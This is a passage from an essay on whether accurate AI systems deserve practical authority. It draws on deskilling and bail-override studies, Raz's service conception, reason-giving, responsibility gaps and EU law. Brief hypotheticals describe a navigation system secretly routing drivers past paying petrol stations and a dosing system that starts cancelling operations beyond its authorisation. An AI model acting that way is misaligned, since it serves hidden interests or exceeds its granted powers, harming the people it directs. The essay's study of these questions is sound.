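Public scrutiny does not seem to help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

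### What reliance does to skill

A doctor who relies on a machine may also get less practice at the work she is supposed to check. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in doctors who perform colonoscopies, which use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous). AI systems can point out possible growths during the examination.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI routinely. According to The Decoder, 19 experienced doctors performed the 1,443 procedures. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures before the change and 22.4 percent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, and reports that exposure to AI still predicted lower detection when the analysis included patients' age and sex.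 Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that most of the doctors got worse, although each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI might have caused the drop. For example, the clinics may have become busier, or the patients examined without AI may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The study also involved only one AI system. According to Rogelberg (2025), Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was speculating when he attributed part of the drop to over-reliance.

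The researchers measured how well doctors found adenomas without help, not how well they corrected the AI system. But the two skills overlap, because a doctor can catch a growth that the system missed only by seeing it herself. Patients might still be better off overall if the system is always on and finds more additional growths than the doctors have stopped noticing, though they would be worse off whenever it broke down.

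### Practical wisdom

Finding adenomas is a narrow skill, and the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry about a much wider one, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. A person with practical wisdom sees what matters in a particular situation and gives each consideration the right weight. People acquire this ability by making judgements, much as they learn the violin by playing it. Aristotle thought using practical wisdom was part of living well.

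If a machine takes over some of a judge's decisions, she gets less practice. Eisikovits and Feldman argue that she may then judge worse in other areas too, and that she loses something valuable in itself. This would be true even if the machine's decisions were fairer than hers.

They recognise the obvious objection that the people hurt by bad judgements should matter more than the judge's moral development. They answer that people don't care only about outcomes, and that society should at least discuss whether fairer outcomes are worth the loss of that development. This answer is weak in a courtroom, where the judge gets the practice and the defendant goes to jail for the judge's mistakes. It is stronger when someone decides how to run her own life, because she both learns from her errors and bears their consequences.

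Other philosophers reply that a person can keep exercising her judgement and still benefit from a machine's better judgement. She works out her own answer, then looks at the machine's and tries to understand the reasons for it. If the answers differ, she takes that as a sign that she may have made a mistake. She will tend to follow the machine, but she will still have practised judging for herself. Critics think this wastes effort, but these philosophers answer that people still walk to places they could reach faster by car, because walking keeps them healthy.

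Their proposal is for an imagined superintelligence that makes no mistakes. With a real machine, a person has to decide when to defer to it, and the radiologists were bad at that even after forming their own opinions. A hospital could keep the exercise without the risk by having a doctor record her diagnosis before she sees the machine's, then using the machine's in the kinds of cases where it has the better record. She would learn from the comparison, and her mistakes in those cases would not harm patients. The hospital would have to pay for her time, which came to nearly three minutes per patient in the radiology experiment.

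### Taking authority back

A hospital can formally withdraw a machine's authority in an afternoon. To stop relying on the machine in practice, it needs a way to notice that the machine is failing and staff who can do the work instead. It may have neither if its staff have lost the skills the work requires.

People without expertise can notice some failures. If a court uses a system to predict missed hearings, a clerk can count how many released defendants fail to appear. But many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored both the radiologists and the AI system against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. If radiologists stopped reading X-rays, a hospital might eventually have no such specialists to ask. The system could then get worse for years, and no one would have a reliable standard to compare it with.

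Losing some skills does little harm. Most people can no longer do long division quickly, but they can check one calculator against another. Checking one AI system against another works less well if both learned from the same records, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

The Polish doctors might recover their skill if they went back to working without AI. A doctor who trained with AI from the start would have to learn that skill for the first time, perhaps with nobody left to teach her. The Decoder reports that experts want hospitals to monitor doctors' performance and have them practise regularly without AI. Practising on patients may mean missing growths that AI would have found. Practising on recordings of old cases with known answers would avoid that risk, but it can't teach a doctor to handle the camera.

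A government or hospital that wants to be able to take authority back therefore has to keep paying people to do work the machine does better. This expense is hardest to justify when the machine has worked well for years, which is also when people have had the most time to lose the skill.

### Dividing the cases

If people are bad at combining the machine's advice with their own judgment, a hospital can give some cases to the machine and others to people. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide X-rays between the two, based on the system's prediction for each one. When the system predicted that a condition was almost certainly absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the system, and they usually did best without seeing the prediction.

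The best division of cases between radiologists and AI depends on how serious a missed diagnosis is relative to the value of a radiologist's time. For one common finding, if a miss were serious enough, radiologists would be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without AI help. Compared with having radiologists read every case, this would reduce the harm from mistakes and save about $4.90 per patient.

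These figures are calculations from the experiment, and no hospital tested the arrangement. There is little other evidence, and only 3 of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work between people and AI in advance. In those 3, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever was better alone, but the result could easily be due to chance.

If the machine handles the cases it classifies with high confidence and radiologists read the rest, radiologists stay in practice, but mostly on difficult images. A trainee probably needs to see many ordinary ones first. Nobody can catch the machine's high-confidence mistakes either, because those cases never reach a person. A hospital could send radiologists a small random sample of those cases without showing them the machine's prediction. This would give trainees some ordinary cases and show how often the machine's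 high-confidence predictions are wrong.

Dividing the cases between people and the machine also abandons the compromise, because the machine's decisions are final in its share of cases. In some settings the law requires a person to make the final decision, so a court or hospital may not be allowed to divide cases this way even if it would reduce errors.

### Allowing overrides only for stated reasons

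A court that has to keep a human decision-maker can restrict the grounds for overruling the machine. That person could still overrule it because of a concrete fact, such as the defendant's broken leg, but not because of a bad feeling about the defendant.

The city that Angelova and colleagues studied had such a rule for the officers who prepared the reports. An officer could recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval, and officers did so in about 8 percent of cases. They could also note aggravating factors that the algorithm did not consider, such as a threat to a victim. These factors predicted misconduct well, so people noticed useful things that the algorithm missed, at least when they had to write them down. The weaker judges gave these factors too little weight.

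But nearly all of the departures the officers recommended were toward harsher treatment. An officer who recommends release may get the blame if the person commits a crime, but if she recommends jailing someone needlessly, there is no crime to blame her for. A rule that requires reasons for departures can make this worse if most of the reasons it allows are reasons to detain. It also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so a tired judge may approve a recommendation she doubts.

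Judges might also give an approved reason for a decision they made on other grounds. A court can't easily detect this in a single case, but it can check whether each type of reason usually turns out to be a good one. If defendants released because they had found stable housing nearly always came back to court, that reason should stay on the list, or housing could be added to the risk score. Reasons for jailing people are harder to check, because no one can observe whether those defendants would have come back if released.

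A court might instead let only its best judges overrule the machine. A judge's past performance helps predict her future performance. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after they allowed for chance. But even with more than three years of cases, their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which judges were better than the algorithm.

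## From better judgement to a right to decide

A doctor may be right that her patient needs an operation, and he may have every reason to take her word for it, but she can't order him to have it. His employer can order him to be at his desk by nine, even if he knows better than his employer when he works well. The fifth premise of the outperformance argument is that people should give authority to whatever they should defer to. Defending that premise requires explaining how better judgement could produce a right to command.

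Joseph Raz developed the most influential account of how better judgement can give someone a right to decide. His argument for letting a better judge's verdict replace one's own is part of a wider theory of commands. He called this theory the service conception because it justifies authority by what authority does for the people under it.

### Raz's service conception

The theory has four main parts:

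- *Dependence thesis.* An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. People already have reason to pay a fair share towards common goods, for example, and a good tax law works out what that share is.
- *Preemption thesis.* A binding directive replaces some of a person's reasons for and against an act.
- *Normal justification thesis.* The normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she would probably do better at what she already has reason to do by treating his directives as binding than by relying on her own judgement.
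- *Independence condition.* On the matter in question, it must be more important for her to act on the right reasons than to decide for herself.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The board has already weighed the risks and benefits, so a member who wants the club to run well should follow the rule instead of acting on her own view of them. She may still think about whether the ban is sensible. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) explains that Raz rules out acting on the reasons that a rule replaces, but not considering them. The ban replaces only the reasons that the board was meant to weigh, so it need not stop her from throwing an inflatable to a drowning child.

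On this theory, a law can have authority over one person and not another. Raz's example is a pharmacologist who knows a great deal about drug safety. She would gain nothing by deferring to the law on that subject, although her neighbour might. Raz therefore doubted states' claim to authority over everyone on every subject.

### Why an accurate machine might qualify

These conditions don't require elections or consent. Raz asks whether people do better by following directives, and researchers can often measure that for a machine, whereas nobody knows a legislature's error rate. His approach also suits machines because it assesses authority person by person. A program that reads chest X-rays might have authority only over the radiologists it outperforms, and only on the kinds of image where it outperforms them.

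The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that everyone has a duty to act on their own moral assessment, so nobody can have a duty to obey. Raz replies that someone who insists on her own judgement may act worse as a result. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he lists his own limited knowledge, possible bias and weak resolve as reasons to think that another person or organisation might judge better. Dawes and Kahneman made similar complaints about experts. A defender of machine authority can ask why such faults could justify obeying a less biased person but not a less biased machine.

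A navigation system seems to meet Raz's conditions easily. A driver wants to reach the station quickly, and the system uses traffic reports she can't see, so she will usually arrive sooner by following it. Few drivers care about choosing their own turns.

Whether a system that recommends treatments should have authority depends on who would have to obey it. A hospital doctor's decisions should be guided mainly by her duties to her patients. If the system chooses treatments better than she does, she would fulfil those duties better by following it, and her wish to decide for herself counts for little against their health.

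Her patient's position is different. Suppose he is a singer, and an operation would give him a 70 percent chance of surviving for five years but ruin his voice, while a drug would give him a 60 percent chance and spare it. Even if the system is right about both figures, he may have good reason to choose the drug. Its developers could ask patients about their priorities and account for the answers. But most people think that a competent adult should decide what happens to his own body even if he decides badly, and the independence condition protects decisions of that kind. The same system could therefore have authority over the doctor but not over the patient.

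The independence condition matters even more for a system that picks careers. Such a system might predict better than a 20-year-old can which job she will find most satisfying at 50. In a similar example from the encyclopedia, government psychologists could direct a man to better friendships than he would choose for himself. It would still be better for him to choose his own friends, even if he understands less well what makes a good one. Much the same seems true of choosing a career, although someone who only wants a steady income may care as little about choosing her job as the driver cares about choosing her turns. The young woman can still ask the system for advice, but she has no duty to take it.

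### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for concluding that someone is in charge because he knows better. Himma makes a similar complaint about Raz in *Just cause you're smarter than me*, arguing that Raz's normal justification thesis fails both as a reason for an individual to accept an authority and as a test of whether a state is legitimate.

*Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) discusses Stephen Darwall's counterexample to the normal justification thesis. A man would provide better for his retirement by simply following a financial expert's directives, and Darwall stipulates that he has no sufficient reason to do otherwise. The thesis seems to give the expert authority over him. Yet if he ignores her and loses money, he has been foolish but hasn't disobeyed anyone, because she has no standing to order him to follow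 her advice.

Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority, but denied that the case refutes his theory. She has epistemic authority, so once she names the best pension fund and the man believes her, he knows as well as she does which one to choose. Treating her advice as an order would not help him any further, so the normal justification thesis no longer applies. McBride points out that this reply works only if the man can know that she knows better, because otherwise he could not learn from what she tells him.

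This reply may save Raz's theory, but it badly damages the fifth premise. A machine whose only qualification is accuracy is in the same position as the financial expert. When the screen shows that the left fork is faster, the driver knows it too, but she doesn't acquire a duty to turn left. She just has whatever reason she had before to save time. A doctor who learns which treatment is best may have a duty to prescribe it, but she owes that duty to the patient, not the machine.

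Raz's reply is incomplete because people often don't do what they know they should. The man might believe the expert and spend the money anyway, so he could do better by treating her advice as an order. But then she helps him by strengthening his resolve, and a simple rule to save a tenth of his income might work just as well.

Raz also assumed that the expert was only advising him on which pension fund to choose if he was going to invest in one. To tell him to invest at all, she would need to know far more about the rest of his life. Similarly, a treatment system can establish which treatment gives the singer the better chance of survival, but not which one he should have.

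### When people need a common plan

According to Raz, things are different when people need to coordinate. No expert can discover which side of the road to drive on before people have settled on one. Someone has to choose, and drivers then have a reason to keep to that side because others will.

Suppose a city has to evacuate before a flood, and a navigation system assigns each car to one of three roads. One driver thinks traffic is moving faster on another road. She may be right, but if everyone in her position switches, that road will jam. Even if she knows everything the system's designers know, she has reason to follow her assigned route, because the plan works only if people stick to it. Raz's theory supports practical authority much better here than in the case of the financial expert.

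Accuracy alone doesn't create authority. If two companies each published an excellent traffic plan, drivers would need to know which one everybody else was following. The city could settle that by choosing one, and drivers would then have good reason to follow it even if it were slightly worse than the other.

Quigley argues that coordination isn't enough either, since a tyrannical government can coordinate people through fear. On his reading of Raz, political authority requires both the power to coordinate people and better judgement about what they have reason to do. An accurate machine might supply the judgement, but somebody would still have to get people to act on it.

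### Who can demand obedience

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, raises the deeper objection that genuine authority entails accountability. A private who ignores a sergeant's lawful order has to answer for it, but a driver who ignores her navigation system doesn't, even if she arrives late as a result. Darwall says that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. A cash prize for believing that the earth is flat would give someone a reason to want that belief, but it would not be evidence that the earth is flat. Darwall argues that, similarly, the benefits of treating someone as an authority don't show that she is one.

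Raz replied that the power to impose duties is separate from a right to be obeyed. By a duty he means a reason that applies whatever a person wants and that replaces competing reasons. Someone can have a duty in this sense without owing it to whoever gave the order. According to the encyclopedia, Raz also needn't say that people should act "as if" they had a duty, because they really have one if they meet his conditions.

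Thomas Christiano's version of a case by Bernard Williams makes this reply harder to accept. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He agrees because he would run it worse than any other candidate, so following their orders would slow production. Obeying the Nazis helps George do what he has reason to do better than acting on his own judgement would, so Raz's thesis seems to give them authority over him, which is hard to believe. Nathan Adams would avoid this result by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise its responsibility for changing what other people have reason to do.

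Developers can test whether a machine is reliable, which is part of being trustworthy, but it is much harder to establish whether the machine recognises its responsibility. A language model can easily write that it accepts responsibility, but that is weak evidence that it recognises anything. The company that runs the model can accept responsibility, so it is a more plausible authority than the machine.

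A more general problem is that people may benefit from following a directive without benefiting from anyone's power to order them to follow it. The encyclopedia raises this objection to using Raz's thesis to explain the power to impose duties. If doctors follow a treatment system because they find its record convincing, their patients benefit from its accuracy. To justify giving the system power over the doctors, the hospital would have to show that the power brings a further benefit, such as better treatment from doctors who would otherwise ignore good advice.

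### Knowing whether to obey

Raz required that people be able to know whether an authority meets his conditions, since otherwise they could obey the right authority only by luck. Placani doubts that they can. She argues that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is. Raz could answer that, on his theory, legitimacy usually consists in meeting the conditions, so there is often nothing further to believe.

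Her other two objections are harder to answer. People may have no way to compare the value of a better outcome with the value of deciding for themselves, and what counts as a better outcome may be too vague. Both problems affect the career system. The 20-year-old can't say how much extra satisfaction would make up for not having chosen her own job, or whether a hard career that made her proud would be better than an easy one she enjoyed. The driver, by contrast, can measure her benefit in minutes. The singer can compare survival rates if the hospital has published results for patients like him, but he can't look up how many percentage points of survival his voice is worth.

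Quigley accepts that people often do better by complying with the law than by thinking through every case, but he denies that this is a good reason for them to set aside their own reasons. He imagines a government that sensibly restricts travel between districts during a pandemic. Someone who lives at the edge of one district has a loved one a few streets away, across the boundary, who is ill and suffering without proper care. She knows little about pandemics, but she knows this person's needs, which the officials who drew the boundary did not. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. Because she can't predict when she will have it, she can't mark out in advance the subjects on which she should stop thinking for herself.

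Raz allowed people to disobey an authority when its mistake is so clear that they can recognize it without working through the issue. Quigley answers that people often suspect a mistake without being sure of it, and that a sensible person would then think about it. Raz later wrote that people should inquire more carefully into an authority's standing when the issue is important. But Quigley argues that if this inquiry can cover everything relevant, the authority excludes no considerations in the cases people care about most.

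Quigley instead proposes that people comply by habit but stop when something seems wrong. Many drivers already treat navigation systems this way, following directions without much thought but slowing down when the route leads onto a farm track. He suggests that people can allow for their own bias by disobeying only when they are, for example, more than 75 percent sure.

That seems right for the driver, who can usually recognise a farm track. It is riskier for people who often see problems where there are none, such as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. A higher threshold won't help a judge who is 95 percent sure and wrong. A court might get better results by requiring such judges to follow the recommendation. But the judges would have to obey because the court can set rules for them, and the machine would have no right of its own to command them.

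### Authority by agreement

Consent can create authority without better judgement. Two tennis players who agree to use an electronic line-calling system must accept its calls even when one of them saw the ball more clearly. They probably agreed because the system is usually accurate, but their obligation comes from the agreement. If they had agreed to a less accurate umpire, they would have to accept the umpire's calls rather than the system's.

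Some philosophers, such as A. John Simmons and Leslie Green, think that nobody may impose duties on another person without her consent. Other critics of Raz think authority requires some special connection between rulers and the people they rule. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community might create this connection, but a machine's accuracy creates neither consent nor membership.

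If an AI system's right to decide rests on consent, that consent has to be genuine. Simmons argues that silence can count as consent only if everyone understands that it does, people know how and when to object, and the consequences of objecting aren't too harmful. A job applicant who ticks a box accepting automated screening has little chance to object if every employer in her field uses it. David Hume made a similar point about people who stay in the country where they were born. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship and can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into the sea.

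An agreement can still bind people who had no good alternative, though. People who buy health insurance because they're afraid to go without it still owe the premiums. And an agreement may have limits even when people enter it freely. John Locke held that no one can consent to being enslaved. The 20-year-old might agree to try whatever job the system picks for a year, but an agreement to obey it for the rest of her life would be much harder to defend.

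### Whose authority the machine carries

Drivers must stop at a red light because it conveys an order from the public authority that installed it, although the light itself has no right to command them. On David Enoch's account, a person exercises authority only if she intends to give someone a reason to act and intends that person to recognise this intention. A traffic light has no intentions, and it is at least disputed whether an AI system does, but the officials who put the AI system to use do have them.

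Unlike a traffic light, an AI system may give directives that surprise the people who installed it, but it can still convey their authority. Officials who hold a draft lottery intend to call up whoever is drawn, without knowing who that will be. Similarly, a hospital's managers could intend its doctors to give whatever treatment the system recommends.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses generative AI and law-making, points out that legal authority always comes from a rule of a particular legal system. A legislature might pass such a rule because a machine is accurate, but the machine would have no legal authority until the rule was in force. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, define practical authority more minimally, as normative authority over action instead of belief. Their definition may leave more room for a machine to hold authority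 itself, but people would still need to know what gives its directives authority.

If a machine only conveys authority, it can't convey more than the people who deploy it have. A hospital can order its doctors to follow the treatment system's recommendations, within the limits of their professional duties. But the hospital has no right to order the singer to have the operation, so it can't give the system that right.

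### Ability and loyalty

Suppose petrol stations pay a navigation company to send drivers slightly out of their way. The system still predicts journey times perfectly, and its accuracy may even help the company find detours that drivers won't notice. Under the dependence thesis, a driver has no duty to take the detour, because the company chose it for its own reasons and not hers. A test of the system's accuracy would not reveal this conflict of interest, because it measures only ability.

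Acting on a person's reasons is different from doing what she wants. A driver who wants to speed past a school has good reason not to, so a system that takes her another way may be acting on her reasons. Raz also allows an authority to pursue some aims that its subjects don't share, such as meeting the needs of its own bureaucracy, as long as it acts mainly on their reasons.

A system can also fail this test without anyone intending it to. The medical product that Obermeyer and colleagues studied failed it by predicting costs instead of illness. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that patients can trust doctors without monitoring every decision partly because their interests are aligned, and that this alignment is often missing with computational systems and the agencies that deploy them. The contrast is weaker when a doctor earns more by operating.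 A patient has reason to ask whose interests affect the advice, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine.

A system that conveys someone else's authority must also stay within what that person authorised. Suppose a hospital authorises a system to set drug doses, and the system also starts cancelling operations. A nurse has no duty to carry out a cancellation on the system's say-so, even if cancelling would be the right decision, because the hospital never gave the system that power. To know whether an instruction binds her, she needs to know what the hospital authorised, and she can't learn that from the system's accuracy.

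## Reasons, respect and responsibility owed to the person affected

Suppose a legislature authorises a benefits agency to decide claims by machine, and the machine does only what the law allows. A woman with a back injury applies for a disability benefit. The machine judges such claims more accurately than the agency's officials did, and it rejects hers. Her rejection letter states only the result, because nobody at the agency can tell which facts in her file led to it.

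A person refused by an agency's AI system can accept that the system makes fewer mistakes than people do and still complain that the agency gave her no reasons, that nobody faced up to what the refusal will do to her, and that she can't find anyone who will answer for a mistake.

### Reasons that she can contest

If an official had rejected the claim, saying that the claimant could walk 200 metres unaided, she could have sent in a letter from her doctor showing that she can't. Without a stated reason, she doesn't know what to challenge.

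Giving people reasons they can use to appeal can matter more than the system's accuracy. Suppose officials wrongly reject 60 of every 1,000 claims but give reasons, and appeals correct 40 of those mistakes, leaving 20 people without money they have a right to. An AI system that replaces the officials wrongly rejects only 30 claims but gives no reasons. Most applicants can't tell what went wrong, so appeals correct just 5 of the mistakes and 25 people go without. If applicants were given reasons and appeals corrected the same proportion of mistakes as before, only 10 would go without.

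Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that giving reasons matters even when it wouldn't change the result. He borrows a comparison from Plato's *Laws*, in which a doctor who treats slaves prescribes without explaining or listening, while a doctor who treats free citizens explains the illness, learns from the patient and gets consent. In the same way, a judge who gives reasons treats the people in court as able to follow an argument and answer it.

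Tasioulas thinks an explanation of a decision must be one that an ordinary person can understand, must justify the decision, and must be what actually produced it. He mentions a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. It may have been right nearly every time, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. Another program predicts the results of American patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court used it to decide cases, a litigant might lose because of who her lawyer was, which would explain the decision but not justify it.

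Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that AI judges can never overcome this problem, because even a system that correctly predicted a good judge's decision would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. This may be too strong for newer language models, which can write out how a rule applies to the facts. But it is hard to show that the reasons a model writes down produced its answer.

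### Whether the demand is a double standard

Defenders of machines reply that people rarely meet these conditions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people can be. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) point out that judges, recruiters and physicians often decide without explaining how. In their three experiments, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022) reports their explanation that we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

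Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks this reply into two premises, that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people and that, if so, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent. Hill argues against the second premise, which does look weak. A health inspector who tells a restaurant to clean its kitchen isn't making a mistake just because the restaurant next door is equally dirty.

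Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard than people. One reason to agree is that a system repeats its mistakes in every case of the same kind. It may also follow a hidden rule that combines harmless-looking facts into a proxy for a forbidden one. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, gives the example of a person's postcode and university together standing in for race.

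The double-standard reply doesn't help the benefits agency much, because officials in many countries already have to state their grounds for refusing a benefit. A post on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, recommends keeping that standard for decisions that involve AI. The agency would explain its decision in ordinary language, without having to show the applicant any mathematics, and tell her how to appeal. A system that can't supply grounds for a refusal would fail this standard, as would an official who gave none.

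Officials sometimes decide first and find a ground afterwards, but the stated ground is still useful because the agency has to defend it. If the woman shows that she can't walk 200 metres, the agency can't uphold the refusal without another ground. An agency could treat reasons written by a language model in the same way. Tasioulas calls a justification that played no part in the decision "fool's gold," and he is right that it can conceal the real cause. But a ground that the applicant can disprove is more useful to her than a true account of a million numerical weights that she can't interpret. The agency can look for hidden causes such as racial bias by comparing results across thousands of applicants, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

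Ross thinks experts are the better comparison. Patients reasonably rely on doctors whose reasoning they couldn't follow without years of training. On this view, people mainly want transparency as evidence that a process is trustworthy, and a good track record might provide that evidence instead. The comparison works best where people can refuse or go elsewhere, as a patient can if she distrusts her surgeon. Someone applying for benefits can't take her claim to a different agency.

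### Someone who bears the weight

Suppose the agency now sends a clear and correct explanation with every refusal. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that grave decisions also call for recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. A judge shows it by making the judgement her own, aware of what it will mean for this particular person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks an AI system can't do it, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. An official who just passes on the system's output doesn't do it either.

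Susienka also says that a person deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people who resemble her in a few respects. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. A caseworker who asks the woman how she manages the stairs is assessing something different from what a score based on her number of prescriptions measures.

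Volokh (2019) replies in *Chief Justice Robots* that people also judge individuals by generalising. A judge who distrusts a witness for being the defendant's close friend relies on how close friends usually behave.

Volokh mainly argues that we should assess judges by their output. He proposes a test in which experts compare a program's written opinions with those of perhaps ten human judges, without knowing which are which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the experts at least as well as the average judge's do. He agrees that a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable, but only as means to fair and sound results. He thinks a program that gets better results without them should be allowed to decide. He would expect it to justify its decisions in writing more often than human judges do, since people would have no other reason to trust it.

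Persuasiveness is a doubtful measure of a good judgement, since inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Lawyers should be harder to fool, but they would need time to check facts and citations.

The appeal to results is stronger when the alternative is a bad human system. Tasioulas recounts a study, cited in *Noise*, of American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. An applicant whom the stricter judge sends back into danger gains little from having faced a human. A man wrongly jailed might also give up any amount of human recognition for a more accurate court.

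Tasioulas cites some evidence that people still want a human judge. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that the offenders she worked with preferred one even though they knew that a human might make more errors. But most of these offenders were presumably guilty, so they had more to gain from mercy than from accuracy. An innocent defendant might choose differently. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge, and she doesn't want to stop them from having one.

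The woman with the back injury has lost something real if one of the officials used to visit applicants at home. But if he spent four minutes on each file and signed a form letter, nobody was taking responsibility for the decisions even before the machine was introduced.

The agency could have an official telephone the applicant to explain the system's decision and listen to her. For Susienka, that would be enough only if the official personally endorsed the decision. An official can't honestly do that without understanding the grounds for the decision and being free to reject it. But officials with that freedom may reverse correct decisions, as most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did. Since the applicant mainly needs the money, it would be hard to justify many extra wrongful refusals so that an official can endorse each one. Susienka's argument is stronger for criminal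 sentences, where a court condemns a person in the community's name as well as deciding what happens to him.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the refusal was wrong, and the woman falls behind with her rent. The official tells her the system decided. The agency blames the company that built the system, and the company blames the agency's records. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004.

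The usual reply is that the law can make the deployer, here the agency, answerable. The Verfassungsblog contribution holds that the agency remains fully responsible for a decision however it was produced. A legislature could require the agency to pay the woman what she missed, plus compensation, whether or not anyone there was careless. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, classes accountability as one of the "easy" problems of AI in law, meaning that we can at least imagine solutions, such as audit trails and liability rules, even if they are expensive and people disagree about them.

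The law also has to hold the right deployer responsible. It could formally close the gap by blaming the official who approved the refusal. But Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, warns that such people can become "moral crumple zones," taking the blame for a system they only partly control. Unlike the official, the agency can retrain or replace the system, so making the agency pay for errors gives it a reason to look for them.

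Tasioulas agrees that people are responsible for designing and adopting a system, but he thinks this is a different kind of responsibility from a judge's. A judge answers to the person in front of her for one ruling, whereas a minister who approves a system answers to all the applicants as a group for decisions that he often couldn't foresee. Tasioulas thinks the judge's kind of responsibility has value even for a litigant who loses and strongly disagrees with the ruling.

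That difference is real in a courtroom, but many large agencies lost this direct responsibility long before they bought any AI. The official who signs a refusal may have relied on a points table that someone else wrote and medical evidence that a contractor gathered. Replacing her with a machine therefore removes less direct responsibility than replacing a judge would.

### An arbitrator that both sides choose

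These complaints are weaker if people choose the machine. In arbitration, both sides of a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it. Volokh suggests testing AI judges there, because many businesses care more about time and money than about empathy.

The American Arbitration Association has started to do something like this. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes the work of Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, on a new kind of legal decision-maker. It would make mistakes, as judges do, but it would have enough time for its cases. When the association introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025, it limited it to construction disputes argued entirely in writing, and both sides have to agree to use it. The system drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and finalises it.

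Under those terms, the machine has no final authority. The human arbitrator answers for the award, although the earlier evidence on human review casts doubt on how often she will catch a mistake. Two building firms that chose a quick and cheap decision about a cracked floor have little reason to complain that nobody bore the moral weight of their dispute. They still need reasons, because the loser has to pay and will want to know whether the arbitrator understood the contract.

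Consent means less if a phone company puts an AI arbitrator in its standard contract. Volokh proposes that a consumer group and a business group agree on test cases and the results they would accept, then approve the arbitrator only if it reaches those results. That would protect customers against a biased arbitrator, but a customer who never read the clause still hasn't chosen AI arbitration.

A benefits agency could also offer applicants a choice, perhaps between a machine's decision today and an official's in three months. But the applicants who most need the money couldn't wait that long, so they would have to accept the machine's decision.

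### What the law requires

European law gives people a limited right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. She has a right not to be subject to them unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or she explicitly consents. Where the decision rests on a contract or her consent, she can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions, for example by letting a benefits agency automate its refusals, must provide its own suitable safeguards.

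A company might try to avoid Article 22 by calculating a score and leaving another company to make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice restricted this in December 2023. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving a poor score for her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a system actually used their data, and that a complicated formula does not meet this requirement.

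The right may become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. There is also no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human intervention, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and August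 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

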